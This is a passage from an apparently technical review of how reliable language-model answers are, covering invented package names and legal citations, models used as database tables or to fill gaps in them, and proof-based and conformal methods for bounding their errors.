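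Churilov had to correct his earlier figures. He had first compared the names with saved lists from 2025, which omitted packages registered since. He had also counted some correct code as wrong, because the name a Python program uses for a package can differ from its name in the registry. These and smaller corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Any such check can show that a name is invented only if the catalogue is complete, up to date and uses the same kind of name.

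The five models invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented the same 104 of them. Asking a second model is therefore a poor way to check that something exists. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the names, at least one with malware. Churilov could not tell how many of the other registrations were attacks, since security researchers also register such names to protect them.

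In Churilov's study, the model chose which packages to mention. The results are very different when the user's request names an invented package. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open-weight models to write code with packages that don't exist. The models went along with 94% of the requests for invented npm packages and 87% of those for invented Rust packages. DeepSeek V3.2 did so for all 22 such requests, although under 5% of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's study were invented. Churilov's figure estimates how often the model invents packages in response to ordinary requests, while the 22 requests test how readily it accepts a user's false assumption, so neither gives a general rate of invention.

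The models were much better at detecting spelling mistakes, a clue that is missing from invented names with ordinary spelling. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, they usually corrected it, and they made an error of this kind only 14% of the time.

Checking every package in the code would still miss some inventions. In 18% of the wrong replies to requests for things that don't exist, the code used only real software and ran normally, but a comment or explanation presented it as the invented package or feature.

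### Invented citations

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. According to the judge's orders, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written. One invented decision carried the docket number of a real but unrelated case. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty.

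Cases like this can't show how often chatbots invent court decisions, because nobody counts the filings in which a chatbot suggested only real ones or the invented ones that no one noticed.

Estimating how often models invent citations requires collecting a set of citations first and then checking all of them. In *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Both models are now obsolete, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Invented references are among the errors that the bound based on facts seen once does not explain.

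Checking that a reference exists also does not catch every error, because a lawyer can cite a real decision for something the court never held. The researcher and the paper in Haiku's answer about Karpathy both exist, so someone would have to look up who wrote the paper to find the mistake.

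## Evaluations of models queried as tables or used to fill gaps in them

When a language model translates a question into SQL, a database still supplies the facts. Some researchers have instead used database software to run the query and the model to supply the rows. The result looks like database output, although no stored table exists.

### A language model in place of a stored table

*Querying Large Language Models with SQL* (Saeed, De Cao and Papotti, 2023) described the first version of such a system, called Galois. The user writes an SQL query and names the tables and columns it needs, but provides no data. As in any database, the software turns the query into a plan, a series of steps such as reading a table, keeping the rows that meet a condition, and joining two tables. To read a table, Galois prompts the model for the values that identify each row, such as the names of cities, and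 repeats the request until no new values appear. Further prompts fill in the other columns, and ordinary code does the joins and calculations.

*Logical and Physical Optimizations for SQL Query Execution over Large Language Models* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presented a fuller version in which only the reading steps, called scans, involve the model. A table scan requests whole rows at once, while a key scan first requests the identifying values and then sends a separate, simpler prompt about each one.

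The paper's example query is for European cities with more than a million people and more than fifteen private hospitals. Galois can put either, both or neither of these conditions in the prompt, then apply any remaining conditions to the returned rows. The paper illustrates four plans. The brackets show the population in millions and the number of private hospitals.

| Condition in the prompt | Rows from the model | Final answer |
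|---|---|---|
| None | Lisbon (0.5, 16), Paris (2.1, 9), Madrid (3.2, 20) | Madrid |
| Both | Rome (2.8, 3), Madrid (3.2, 20) | Rome, Madrid |
| More than fifteen hospitals | Zurich (0.4, 18), Utrecht (0.3, 10) | no cities |
| More than a million people | Madrid (3.2, 20), Paris (2.1, 9), Berlin (3.8, 16) | Madrid, Berlin |

In a real database, all four plans would give the same answer, because they apply the same conditions to the same rows in different orders. Here they give four different answers. Berlin meets both conditions but appears only when the prompt mentions population alone. Rome, listed with three hospitals, stays in the second answer because that plan leaves both conditions to the model and never checks them again. Even the last answer is incomplete by the paper's own figures, since another illustration, of a table scan with the same condition in the prompt, also lists London,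 with 34 hospitals.

To choose a plan, Galois prompts the model to rate its confidence in each condition as high or low. If only one condition gets a high rating, Galois includes just that condition in the prompt. If several do, it includes all the conditions, and if none does, it includes none.

Galois also uses the model's stated confidence to choose between scans. The model gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can list the identifying values, and Galois raises that number to the power of the number of columns requested. For Llama 3.1 70B, it uses a key scan if the result is above 0.6 and a table scan otherwise. A confidence of 0.9 therefore leads to a key scan for three columns (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) but a table scan for five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). On a set of geography questions, Galois picked the better scan 75% of the time.

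### How accurate the tables were

Satriani and colleagues evaluated Galois on 92 queries. For 77 of them, on subjects such as geography, films and presidents, the data had to come from the model's parametric knowledge. For the other 15, the prompt included passages from documents about football matches and large companies.

They compared Galois with two simpler methods, asking the model the question in plain language and giving it the whole SQL query to answer directly. They report that Galois was up to 144% better than plain questions and 29% better than direct SQL. Both figures come from the 77 memory-only queries, with Llama 3.1 70B as the model:

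| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Plain question | Direct SQL | Galois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual values (F1) | 0.237 | 0.431 | 0.563 |
| Agreement on the number of rows | 0.462 | 0.659 | 0.835 |
| Share of expected rows returned correctly | 0.065 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Average of the three | 0.254 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

The 144% is the rise in the average from 0.254 to 0.622. Even with Galois, more than half of the expected rows were missing or contained an error. Precision (the share of returned values that are right) and recall (the share of expected values that the system returns) were both roughly 0.6. Satriani and colleagues also tried discarding rows that the model had assigned a low probability. This raised precision and lowered recall, but even at the strictest threshold, 0.995, precision was at most about two thirds.

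The scoring was also lenient, since it accepted any number within 10% of the true one. If a city has 950,000 people and the model gives 1.04 million, the value counts as right, but the city wrongly passes a filter for cities with more than a million people.

Accuracy depended on how well known the subject was. Galois scored 0.862 on 13 questions about presidents of the United States and 0.482 on the same 13 questions about presidents of Venezuela.

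Models do even worse on larger tables. *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 696 questions whose answers averaged 27 rows and five columns. The best model, GPT-4.1, returned 24.7% of the expected rows correctly. In a table of American counties, one model gave the area of Maricopa County as 8,500 square miles, but it gave the correct figure, 9,224, when asked about that county alone. As the number of requested columns rose from one to fifty, the accuracy of a given column fell from 1.0 to 0.2. A model may therefore be able to supply a fact that it gets wrong in a table, so its answers to single questions are not a reliable guide to its accuracy in tables.

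In *Large Language Models as Digital Libraries* (2026), Cazzaro and Silvello found that plain questions beat every version of Galois with all three models they tested, the opposite of the result in the Galois evaluation. They rebuilt Galois in Python and wrote 140 queries about paintings, artists and museums, and another 140 about Europeana, a catalogue that combines the records of many cultural institutions.

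The three studies used similar models and measured the share of expected rows that came back correct. In the last column, the model supplies the data and ordinary code runs the rest of the query, as in Galois.

| Questions | Model | Plain question | Direct SQL | Query split into steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galois evaluation | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.065 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| RelationalFactQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.149 | 0.155 | 0.157 |
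| RelationalFactQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.247 | 0.096 | 0.174 |
| Paintings | Llama 3 70B | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.488 |
| Europeana | Llama 3 70B | 0.440 | 0.412 | 0.312 |

The scores for plain questions range from 0.065 to 0.857 even among the Llama models, so the questions and prompts probably matter more than the method. The new implementation may also explain part of the disagreement. The simplest version of Galois averaged 0.531 in the original evaluation but 0.161 on the paintings, with a similar model. Together, the studies don't establish that splitting a query into steps makes the answers more accurate.

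The paintings results also show that a model can score high on individual values and still return the wrong number of rows. With plain questions, Llama 3 70B scored 0.979 for individual values but only 0.217 for agreement on the number of rows, so a count of the rows would typically have been wrong by a factor of several. Since the answers contained most of the expected rows, they probably had far too many rows, made up mostly of values that belonged somewhere in the correct answer.

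Cazzaro and Silvello checked 60 claims that the scoring had rejected. They attributed 35 of the rejections to errors by the models and 21 to faults in the reference data, and left four undecided. In one reference table, the "2" from the Hermitage Museum's address, "Palace Square, 2", had ended up in the city column, so the correct answer, Saint Petersburg, counted as an error. Eleven of the 21 claims were valid facts missing from the reference data, which the scoring had treated as false under the closed-world assumption. The sample took equal numbers of claims from each model and collection, so these proportions are not estimates for all rejected claims.

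### Why a correct plan does not make the answers certain

Saeed and colleagues wanted Galois to give answers that are correct and complete relative to the information stored in the model. Certain answers are also guaranteed only relative to a record, and that guarantee requires the record to stay the same from one query to the next. But the area returned for Maricopa County changed with the number of columns requested, and the list of cities changed with the conditions in the prompt, so there was no fixed set of rows on which to base a guarantee. Saeed and colleagues also acknowledged that anything the model returns may be either reliable knowledge or a guess.

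We could fix the rows by saving the results of each scan. Database software would then run the rest of the plan without mistakes, but the answers could still be false. Suppose a query needs the four Grand Slam tennis tournaments:

| Tournament | City |
|---|---|
| Australian Open | Melbourne |
| French Open | Paris |
| Wimbledon | London |
| US Open | New York |

The scan returns every row except the French Open. A user has a list of three cities, Madrid, New York and Paris, and wants to know which of them do not host a Grand Slam tournament:

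```sql
SELECT city FROM Cities
WHERE city NOT IN
  (SELECT city FROM GrandSlams)
```

The query returns Madrid and Paris. Paris is wrong, although all three scanned rows are true and the software ran the query correctly. The table below compares this with two other questions, and with a scan that finds all four tournaments but wrongly adds the Madrid Open.

| Question | True answer | French Open missing | Madrid Open added |
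|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the three cities host one? | New York, Paris | New York | Madrid, New York, Paris |
| Which of the three cities do not? | Madrid | Madrid, Paris | no cities |
| How many tournaments are there? | 4 | 3 | 5 |

For the first question, a missing row hides a right answer but doesn't produce a false one because, as in the proof about naïve evaluation, adding rows never removes an answer to a positive query. Filters, joins and unions therefore produce only true answers if every scanned row is true. For "A but not B", the rows scanned for A must be true and the rows scanned for B must include every true one. An exact count needs every scanned row to be true and no true row to be missing, unless the errors happen to cancel out.

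Scans of language models don't come with completeness statements. Galois stops when a prompt produces nothing new, or after ten rounds in the experiments, but neither stopping condition shows that the list is complete. Libkin's 0–1 law can't establish completeness either, because it assumes that no rows are missing.

In the extreme case, a scan returns no rows. Cazzaro and Silvello also tested GPT-5.2 through Microsoft's Azure service, where it returned nothing for 121 of the 140 plain questions about paintings and for all 140 direct SQL queries. They suspect that content filters played a part, because art catalogues use subject labels such as "Nude", and they warn against reading the results as a measure of the model's ability. Any join that uses an empty scan is empty too, while a NOT IN query like the one above returns every city.

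The effect of missing rows therefore depends on where in a query the model supplies the data. If the model supplies only candidates, and the rows to exclude come from a company's own complete table, missing candidates cannot make an answer false. A user can also check a positive answer by checking the few rows it came from, such as the one row showing that New York hosts a Grand Slam tournament. Checking the rows that are there is not enough to confirm that Madrid does not host one, because that answer depends on the whole list.

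None of these evaluations covered the leading models of late 2026, which may well make errors of this kind less often.

### Filling gaps with a model's estimates

Other systems start with a real table and use a model only for the missing parts. Filling a missing value with an estimate is called imputation. In *Hybrid Querying Over Relational Databases and Large Language Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2024) removed columns from four real databases, including the publishers of comic-book superheroes, and had models fill them in again. With GPT-4 Turbo, 48.2% of the generated data was correct, and 40.0% of the 120 test queries gave the right result. *SEMA-SQL* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that can add a missing column while a query runs, such as the year each basketball player entered the NBA draft.

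In March 2026, the largest of these comparisons tested how well models fill scattered gaps in tables. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, compared five language models with six other methods on 29 datasets, of which 20 were public and nine were synthetic. They deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values in three ways:

- **Completely at random:** every value was equally likely to go missing.
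- **Depending on another column:** for example, blood pressure might be missing more often for older patients.
- **Depending on the value itself:** high values were more likely to go missing.

The table gives the average error as a share of the column's range. If ages run from 20 to 80, an error of 0.2 is 12 years. MICE is a statistical method that repeatedly predicts each column from the others, and missForest does something similar with decision trees. The results on public data are for 10% of values missing, and those on synthetic data combine all three rates.

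| Datasets | Why values are missing | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | MICE | missForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Completely at random | 0.172 | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.218 |
| Public | Depends on another column | 0.234 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.242 |
| Public | Depends on the value itself | 0.325 | 0.361 | 0.439 | 0.440 |
| Synthetic | Completely at random | 0.208 | 0.225 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
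| Synthetic | Depends on another column | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.160 | 0.224 |
| Synthetic | Depends on the value itself | 0.422 | 0.433 | 0.429 | 0.425 |

On the public datasets, Gemini and Claude did significantly better overall than the statistical methods, while the other three models had no clear lead. On the synthetic datasets, MICE was best for the first two patterns of missing values, and all four methods were about equal for the third. Errors varied a lot between the synthetic datasets, with standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.15, so nine datasets give only a rough estimate of MICE's lead.

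### Recall or inference

Mangussi and colleagues suggest that the models did well on public data because of what they had learned in training. The researchers asked Gemini to suggest 20 datasets because they wanted data that the models were likely to have seen. The synthetic tables contained numbers and categories with no real-world meaning, so a model could fill the gaps only by finding patterns in the rows it was given.

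Training could have helped in two ways. A model might have memorised the rows of the *Iris* dataset, which many tutorials reproduce. Or it might have learned general facts, such as how petal length and width are related, and applied them to rows it had never seen. Memorised rows would be useless for a hospital's new patients, but general knowledge could help a great deal. The benchmark can't distinguish the two because its synthetic data removed both the familiar rows and the meaningful columns. A clearer test would use new, unpublished measurements, once with the real column names and once with neutral labels. If a model did well only with the real names, that would be evidence of general knowledge, since it could not have memorised the rows.

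Familiarity doesn't explain all of the results either. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which is also very well known, no language model beat the best traditional method for any rate or pattern of missing values. The models received only 40 rows and ten columns at a time, which split this wide dataset into nine pieces, while *Iris* fitted into one. Mangussi and colleagues think that the splitting hid relationships between columns.

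A model cannot work out a school's phone number by reasoning if the number is in neither its training data nor its prompt. *Data Imputation with Limited Data Redundancy Using Data Lakes* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LakeFill, which searches a large collection of tables for rows that might contain a missing value and passes them to a model. From memory alone, GPT-4o correctly filled 80.9% of the gaps in tables from Wikipedia, but only 11.2% of those in tables about Chicago schools, where the missing values were details such as addresses and phone numbers. With the rows that LakeFill found, it correctly filled 90.7% and 97.8%, respectively.

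Mangussi and colleagues' benchmark could not measure whether a model detects such cases, because the prompt forbade it to leave a gap. After three invalid replies, the software inserted the column's average. GPT-4.1 Nano needed this substitute in 14.9% of cases on the synthetic data, while Gemini and Claude never did. This shows only that the replies from Gemini and Claude had the right format, since a correctly formatted number can still be far from the true one, but the paper treats it as a sign that those two models did not hallucinate.

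### What an unmarked estimate hides

Suppose a model fills Ben's gap in the clinic's table with J45 (asthma), the same code as Cal's, and the software saves this like any other entry. The record then has only one possible world, instead of one for each code. Ben becomes a "certain" answer to "Who has no G10 diagnosis?", and the number of asthma patients becomes exactly two instead of one or two. No query can distinguish the model's guess from a doctor's diagnosis, because the table no longer shows where each code came from.

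Imputation can also remove answers that used to be certain. In the earlier example with two tables, it was certain that Dr Diaz treats Ben, because the same marked null appeared in both. If a model fills one gap with J45 and the other with E11, the code for type 2 diabetes, the two values no longer match, and the query that joins the tables returns no doctor for Ben. This can happen even if each estimate is reasonable by itself.

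Marking each estimate prevents much of this damage. LakeFill works in two stages. In the first, the model may fill a gap only if the retrieved rows support the value, and it can refuse. In the second, it makes a plausible guess for each remaining gap, and the result carries the tag "[Relaxed]". In the paper's example, the first stage gives the American footballer Julius Peppers's position as defensive end but refuses to name his team for 2013. The second stage guesses New York, with a confidence of 0.5, but he played for Chicago that year. The tag lets a user exclude such guesses from a query. The first stage doesn't produce certain answers either, since a retrieved row may be false or about someone else.

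Any answer that depends on the estimate must also be marked. A conditional table could do this by attaching the condition x = J45 to the second asthma patient, which means "There are two asthma patients if Ben has asthma".

### When an estimate is what the user needs

Many statistical and machine-learning methods cannot run on a table with gaps. Dropping every incomplete row may waste most of the data, and it can bias the result if some kinds of people have more gaps in their records than others. For these methods, leaving gaps empty to avoid false values may be worse than filling them with good estimates.

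Estimates are also safer for some questions than for others. Suppose a clinic has no blood pressure reading for 50 of its 1,000 patients. The other 950 average 130, and every reading must lie between 80 and 200. If all the missing readings were 80, the overall average would be 127.5, and if all were 200, it would be 133.5. The average certainly lies within that range, so an imputed estimate of 130 is at most 3.5 points off. For a single patient whose reading is missing, only the range from 80 to 200 is certain. An estimate might be good enough for planning the clinic's budget but not for choosing that patient's dose.

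For larger gaps, or quantities without known limits, the guaranteed range may be too wide to be useful. The size of the error then depends on why the values are missing. Random errors partly cancel in an average, but if high readings go missing more often, estimates based on the rest tend to be too low. In Mangussi and colleagues' benchmark, this was the hardest pattern for every method. Gemini's error of 0.325 on the public datasets would correspond to about 39 points on a blood pressure scale from 80 to 200.

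Statisticians often use multiple imputation to keep some of this uncertainty. They fill the gaps several times with different plausible values, run the analysis on each completed table, and report how much the results vary. Each completed table is one possible world, so this checks a sample of likely worlds. If Ben has no G10 diagnosis in any of twenty completed tables, that is good evidence that he doesn't have one, but it isn't a guarantee, because the sample may not include a world where he does.

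## Methods that try to guarantee a model's answers

When a method offers a guarantee for a language model's answers, the proof covers one part of the process and assumes that the rest is right. To judge the method, we need to know which part the proof covers and how often the rest goes wrong.

### Translating questions for a database

One approach uses the model only to translate the user's question into a query, which database software then runs. In Galois, by contrast, the model supplied the rows. If the software uses a sound method, such as Guagliardo and Libkin's rewritten SQL, every answer it returns is certain relative to the query, the tables and the assumption about missing rows, but there is no guarantee that the query matches the question.

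Suppose a clinic wants to know which patients do not have Huntington's disease, and the model's query uses G20, the code for Parkinson's disease, instead of G10. A sound evaluation returns Ana and Cal as certain answers to that query, because neither has G20 in any possible world, but Ana has Huntington's disease. This mistake is realistic, since over 40% of the codes each model gave in Born and colleagues' test were real but wrong.

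In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) measured how often a leading model correctly translates questions into database queries. They let Claude Opus 5.5 explore each database and run up to eight queries before giving its final one. It was right on 77.26% of 796 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of large, untidy databases. On 227 questions about databases published after its training data ended, it was right 95.6% to 97.4% of the time. The true error rate remains uncertain because BIRD's reference answers contain known mistakes and the new questions may be easier.

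Memorization could also have inflated the scores on public benchmarks. Opus reproduced word for word 48% to 92% of the reference queries from three public collections without seeing any table or column names. But its accuracy held up when the researchers changed every name in the test databases.

These scores count a query as right if it returns the same rows as the reference query, which tests it in only one possible world. On the clinic's current table, a query for patients with J45 returns Cal, and so does a sound query for patients without G10. The two queries would give different answers if the clinic added a patient with a third disease.

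Restricting what a model can write removes some errors, such as invented columns. Memon and colleagues also built a smaller model that fills slots in a fixed query plan. It can choose only columns that exist, and it takes the values for its conditions from the question or the database, but it answered only 68.03% of BIRD's hidden test questions correctly.

If the record is a document instead of a table, the model has to translate the record too. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn reference documents into SQL databases and query them to check a chatbot's replies. This raised its F1 score for detecting unsupported replies from 61.6 to 71.3 out of 100. In a manual check of 150 documents, however, the databases fully captured only 85.33%. A lost fact has the same effect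 as a missing row and can make a query with "not" return a wrong answer.

Translation does make errors easier to find, because a reader who knows SQL and the codes can see G20 in the query. A bare list of names would not show the mistake.

### Keeping what many samples share

A system can also sample many answers from a model and keep only what they have in common. This looks like the definition of certain answers, which takes the intersection over all possible worlds. The resemblance is closest if the model fills the gaps in a table n times and software runs the query on each completed table. As long as every completed table W₁, …, Wₙ is an allowed world,

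certain(Q, D) ⊆ Q(W₁) ∩ … ∩ Q(Wₙ)

The samples are only some of the possible worlds, so the answers common to all of them include every certain answer but may also include some that are not certain.

As with multiple imputation, the samples for Ben may not include the world with G10. If the model picks G10 once in 12,000 samples, the chance that 100 samples all give him some other code is about 99.2%. A 95% chance of seeing G10 at least once would require about 36,000 samples.

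Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model never produces the right world. A model that always fills Ben's gap with J45 will be perfectly consistent, whatever disease he has. For this reason, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, distinguishes between the probability distribution the model samples from and the true one. If all 20 samples are J45, no answer occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new is zero. This is a reasonable estimate of what the model will do next, but it contains no information about which disease Ben has.

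A vote among several models has the same weakness, because models can make the same errors. In Churilov's study, all five models invented some of the same package names.

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme give an example where even a vague summary of a model's sampled answers was false. They sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3 8B. When the question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the leading answer, Kyiv, was wrong. A broader claim that the birthplace was a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine covered more of the samples but was also false. The claim became true only when it was widened to a major cultural centre anywhere in Ukraine.

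They also tested using agreement to decide whether the system should answer or abstain. The system answered only if the share of its 100 samples giving the most common answer reached a threshold. As the threshold rose, accuracy became unstable when the system abstained on most questions, rather than approaching 100% as it should have if full agreement meant certainty.

### Looking for a counterexample

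An answer is not certain if it fails in even one possible world. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct* applies this idea to computer code, where a model usually sees only a fragment of a program. A completion adds the missing parts, just as a possible world fills the gaps in a table. A claim about the fragment is "realizable" if it holds in at least one admissible completion and "locally true" if it holds in all of them. These terms correspond to possible and certain answers.

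In one example, a short function receives a structure s, which is a block of memory with a field called a. The function notes where the data of a begin, sets the whole of s to zero, and returns the first item of those data. Does it always return zero? The fragment omits the definition of s, and two definitions give different answers:

- **The numbers are inside s.** The function erases them, so it always returns zero.
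- **The field holds only the address of numbers elsewhere in memory.** The function erases the address but not the numbers, so it may return something else.

"It always returns zero" is therefore not certain.

The paper's other main example is a real AI-written bug report about cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. A function checks that a text's stated length is less than 40, then copies the text into a 40-byte space. According to the report, the copy could overflow, or write past the end of that space. The text and its stated length both come from another function, which the code fragment doesn't include.

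If that other function returns the correct length, the check prevents any overflow. But the paper describes a version that compiles, returns 40 characters without the usual end marker, and gives their length as 20. The check then passes and the copy overflows. So the reported bug is possible if the missing function can be any code that compiles, but not if it has to behave as its name and outputs suggest. The real function does behave that way, and cURL's developers rejected the report.

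A completion that demonstrates a claim is called a witness. One witness is enough to prove that a bug is possible, and one completion in which the code is unsafe is enough to refute a claim that it is always safe. Failing to find such a completion does not prove that the bug is impossible or that the code is safe. The coNP result for databases has the same asymmetry.

The paper tested a tool called WitGen, which uses GPT-5.4 to write the missing code and run it. A separate check, such as a program that detects memory errors, then determines whether the claimed bug occurred. WitGen had up to three attempts per report.

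| Reports | Number | Acceptable witness | Unrealistic witness | No witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real security vulnerabilities | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| Real errors in solutions to coding problems | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| False AI-written reports about cURL | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| False errors in solutions to coding problems | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

WitGen found no witness for 23 reports, seven of which described real vulnerabilities. A developer who dismissed every report without a witness would have missed those seven.

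The unrealistic witnesses arise because it is hard to decide which completions are admissible. One false cURL report was about a function that stores a character without checking for space. WitGen wrote a program that called it twice with room for only one character, which caused a real overflow. The developers objected that the function's callers always check for space first. Another report was right only if the computer stored times as 65-bit numbers, which the C language standard allows but no modern system does.

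WitGen found witnesses for 19 of the 27 false reports when it could use any code that compiled, for 11 under its normal instructions, and for none after the researchers added context to the prompts. The last result is weaker than it looks, because the added context stated the same conditions the researchers used to judge the witnesses.

WitGen's normal instructions let the model decide which completions are admissible. A compiler can confirm that a witness runs, and a memory checker that the error occurs, but no outside tool can confirm that the completion is reasonable. GPT-5 rejected the dishonest cURL function because such a function would not ordinarily behave that way, which is a judgement of plausibility. Excluding worlds as implausible can turn a guess into a certain answer by definition. If we rule out G10 for Ben because it is rare, "Ben has no G10 diagnosis" holds in every remaining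 world.

The clinic's record avoids this difficulty because the list of codes defines which values are allowed. A complete search is also possible, because trying G10, J45 and one other code in Ben's row is enough. A missing piece of a program, however, can take infinitely many forms, and usually no short list represents them all.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct answer. It needs past cases with known answers. Suppose the clinic has n patients with confirmed codes, and a model assigns each possible code a probability. The score of a code is one minus its probability, so less probable codes have higher scores.

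Let s be the score of Ben's true code. The method assumes that Ben and the past patients are exchangeable, which means that every order of the n + 1 patients is equally likely. Ben's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. Let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest of the past scores. It follows that

P(s ≤ q) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The method returns every code with a score of at most q. Ben's true code is in that set exactly when s ≤ q, so the set contains it with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 past patients and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score and the probability is at least 90%.

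The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model gives many true codes high scores, which raises q and makes the set larger. For α = 0.001 the clinic needs at least 999 past patients, because with fewer, k is greater than n and the method has to return every code. At α = 0 it always returns every code, so it guarantees only that Ben has some diagnosis, which was already certain.

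For any larger α, the guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose one patient in ten has a parent with Huntington's disease. A 90% guarantee can hold even if the set omits the true code for all of them, as long as it includes the true code for everyone else. Exchangeability can also fail. If patients with G10 often ask for their code to be left blank, the patients with confirmed codes are not like the patients with blanks, and the guarantee doesn't apply to Ben.

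### Removing claims or making them vaguer

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality for language models in 2024. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the method drops uncertain claims from a long answer so that what remains is correct with a chosen probability. It sets the cut-off using past answers whose claims somebody has checked. The guarantee does not cover how much useful text remains, since even an empty answer meets it by containing no false claims. The method also does little for an answer that consists of a single claim, such as the name of a city, because it can only keep the claim or drop it.

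Jiang and colleagues instead make the claim less specific, so that it is true in more possible worlds. For example, a model that would have guessed Los Angeles as the largest city in the United States can answer "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer. Their system groups the sampled answers by meaning, builds larger and larger sets around the most common one, and has GPT-4o write a claim to describe each set. It then uses questions with known answers to choose how vague the claims should be. With high probability over the choice of those questions, the average error rate stays below a chosen limit.

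On SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, Llama 3 8B's answers, rewritten to be vaguer, were right more often than GPT-4o's specific answers, 38.2% of which were right. Vague answers are easier to get right, so the smaller model did not necessarily know more. A separate measure of informativeness fell steadily as the answers became vaguer. The rewriting also introduced errors. In a manual check of 53 claims, the answers that fitted a claim did not always match the set of answers it was meant to represent (precision was 0.81 and recall 0.91).

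### Answers the model did not sample

A set built from sampled answers can't contain an answer that the model never gave. Noorani and colleagues therefore add a label for "everything else". A set with this label always counts as containing the correct answer, so the label is a form of abstention. Their method uses the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to draw more samples and when to include the label. It then sets the threshold using past questions with known answers, so the guarantee applies to the correct answer and not just to the answers the model tends to give.

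They tested it on school maths problems with Mixtral 8x7B and a target of 95%. The method needed the label for 16% of problems, while two earlier methods that they had adapted to use the label needed it for 70% and 61%.

The averages do not show how reliable the more informative sets were. One of the earlier methods had an overall success rate of 93%, but 70% of its sets had the label and so could not fail. Its other sets must have contained the right answer only about 77% of the time. The corresponding figure for the new method is about 94%. The promised 95% therefore may not apply to a short list without the label.

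### Flagging errors in extracted tables

Conformal methods can also select which of a model's outputs a person should check. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to fill database tables from documents. Simple classifiers use the model's internal activity to estimate whether each extracted value is wrong, and the system flags suspicious values for review. A theorem guarantees that the system will flag a wrong value with probability at least 1 − α, if the new values are exchangeable with those used for calibration.

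With α = 0.15, accuracy after correction was about 99% on four of the five datasets, up from between 87% and 97%. On one of them, called Spider, the results for other settings show the cost:

| Setting | Share of data reviewed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 93.8% |
| α = 0.5 | 4.9% | 94.7% |
| α = 0.3 | 9.2% | 97.5% |
| α = 0.01 | 31% | 99.8% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the theorem. At α = 0.5, the system should flag at least half of the errors on average. If reviewers correct everything flagged, the error rate should fall from 6.2% to 3.1% or less, but it fell only to 5.3%. One possible reason is that the paper's selection rule counts all the calibration values, while the theorem concerns only the wrong ones. Most values are right, so a rule that does well on values in general can still miss most of the errors.

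The calibration sample is also small, at 150 values per query. At a 6% error rate, only about nine of those values are wrong, but by the formula for k, a guarantee of catching 99% of errors requires at least 99 wrong values.

The labels for calibration can come from people or from a committee of stronger models. With a committee, the guarantee is relative to those models' labels rather than the contents of the documents. Chao and colleagues also supplied the correct SQL for every question, so their results exclude errors in translating questions into SQL.

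### Logic over a model's own judgements

The remaining approach takes its facts from the model and guarantees the reasoning. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, connect a model to a formal reasoner. For each basic statement, such as "Valium is addictive", they ask the model in one prompt whether it can verify the statement and in another whether it can refute it. The table shows the four possible combinations of answers and how often each occurred for three large models on statements from SimpleQA.

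| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 22.8% |
| no | yes | false | 35.7% |
| yes | yes | contradiction | 31.0% |
| no | no | no information | 10.6% |

Contradictions are therefore common, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction implies every statement. For example, "Valium is addictive" implies "Valium is addictive or Ben has G10". If Valium is also not addictive, then Ben must have G10. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, where this inference is invalid, so a contradiction about Valium affects only conclusions that depend on Valium.

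They prove that the reasoning is sound and complete. Soundness means that any conclusion the rules derive holds under every assignment of truth values that makes the premises hold, and completeness means that the rules can derive every such conclusion. The proof relies on storing the model's first verdict on each basic statement and reusing it from then on. The stored verdicts therefore form an assignment of truth values, and the standard theorems for this logic cover all such assignments. The proof also assumes that the prompts express the formal statements faithfully.

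The theorem does not require the verdicts to be true. If the model wrongly refutes "Ben has G10", the reasoner can validly conclude that he may join the control group. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that such errors lead to unsound conclusions, as false entries in any knowledge base would. The soundness that the theorem establishes is therefore different from never returning an answer that the record leaves open.

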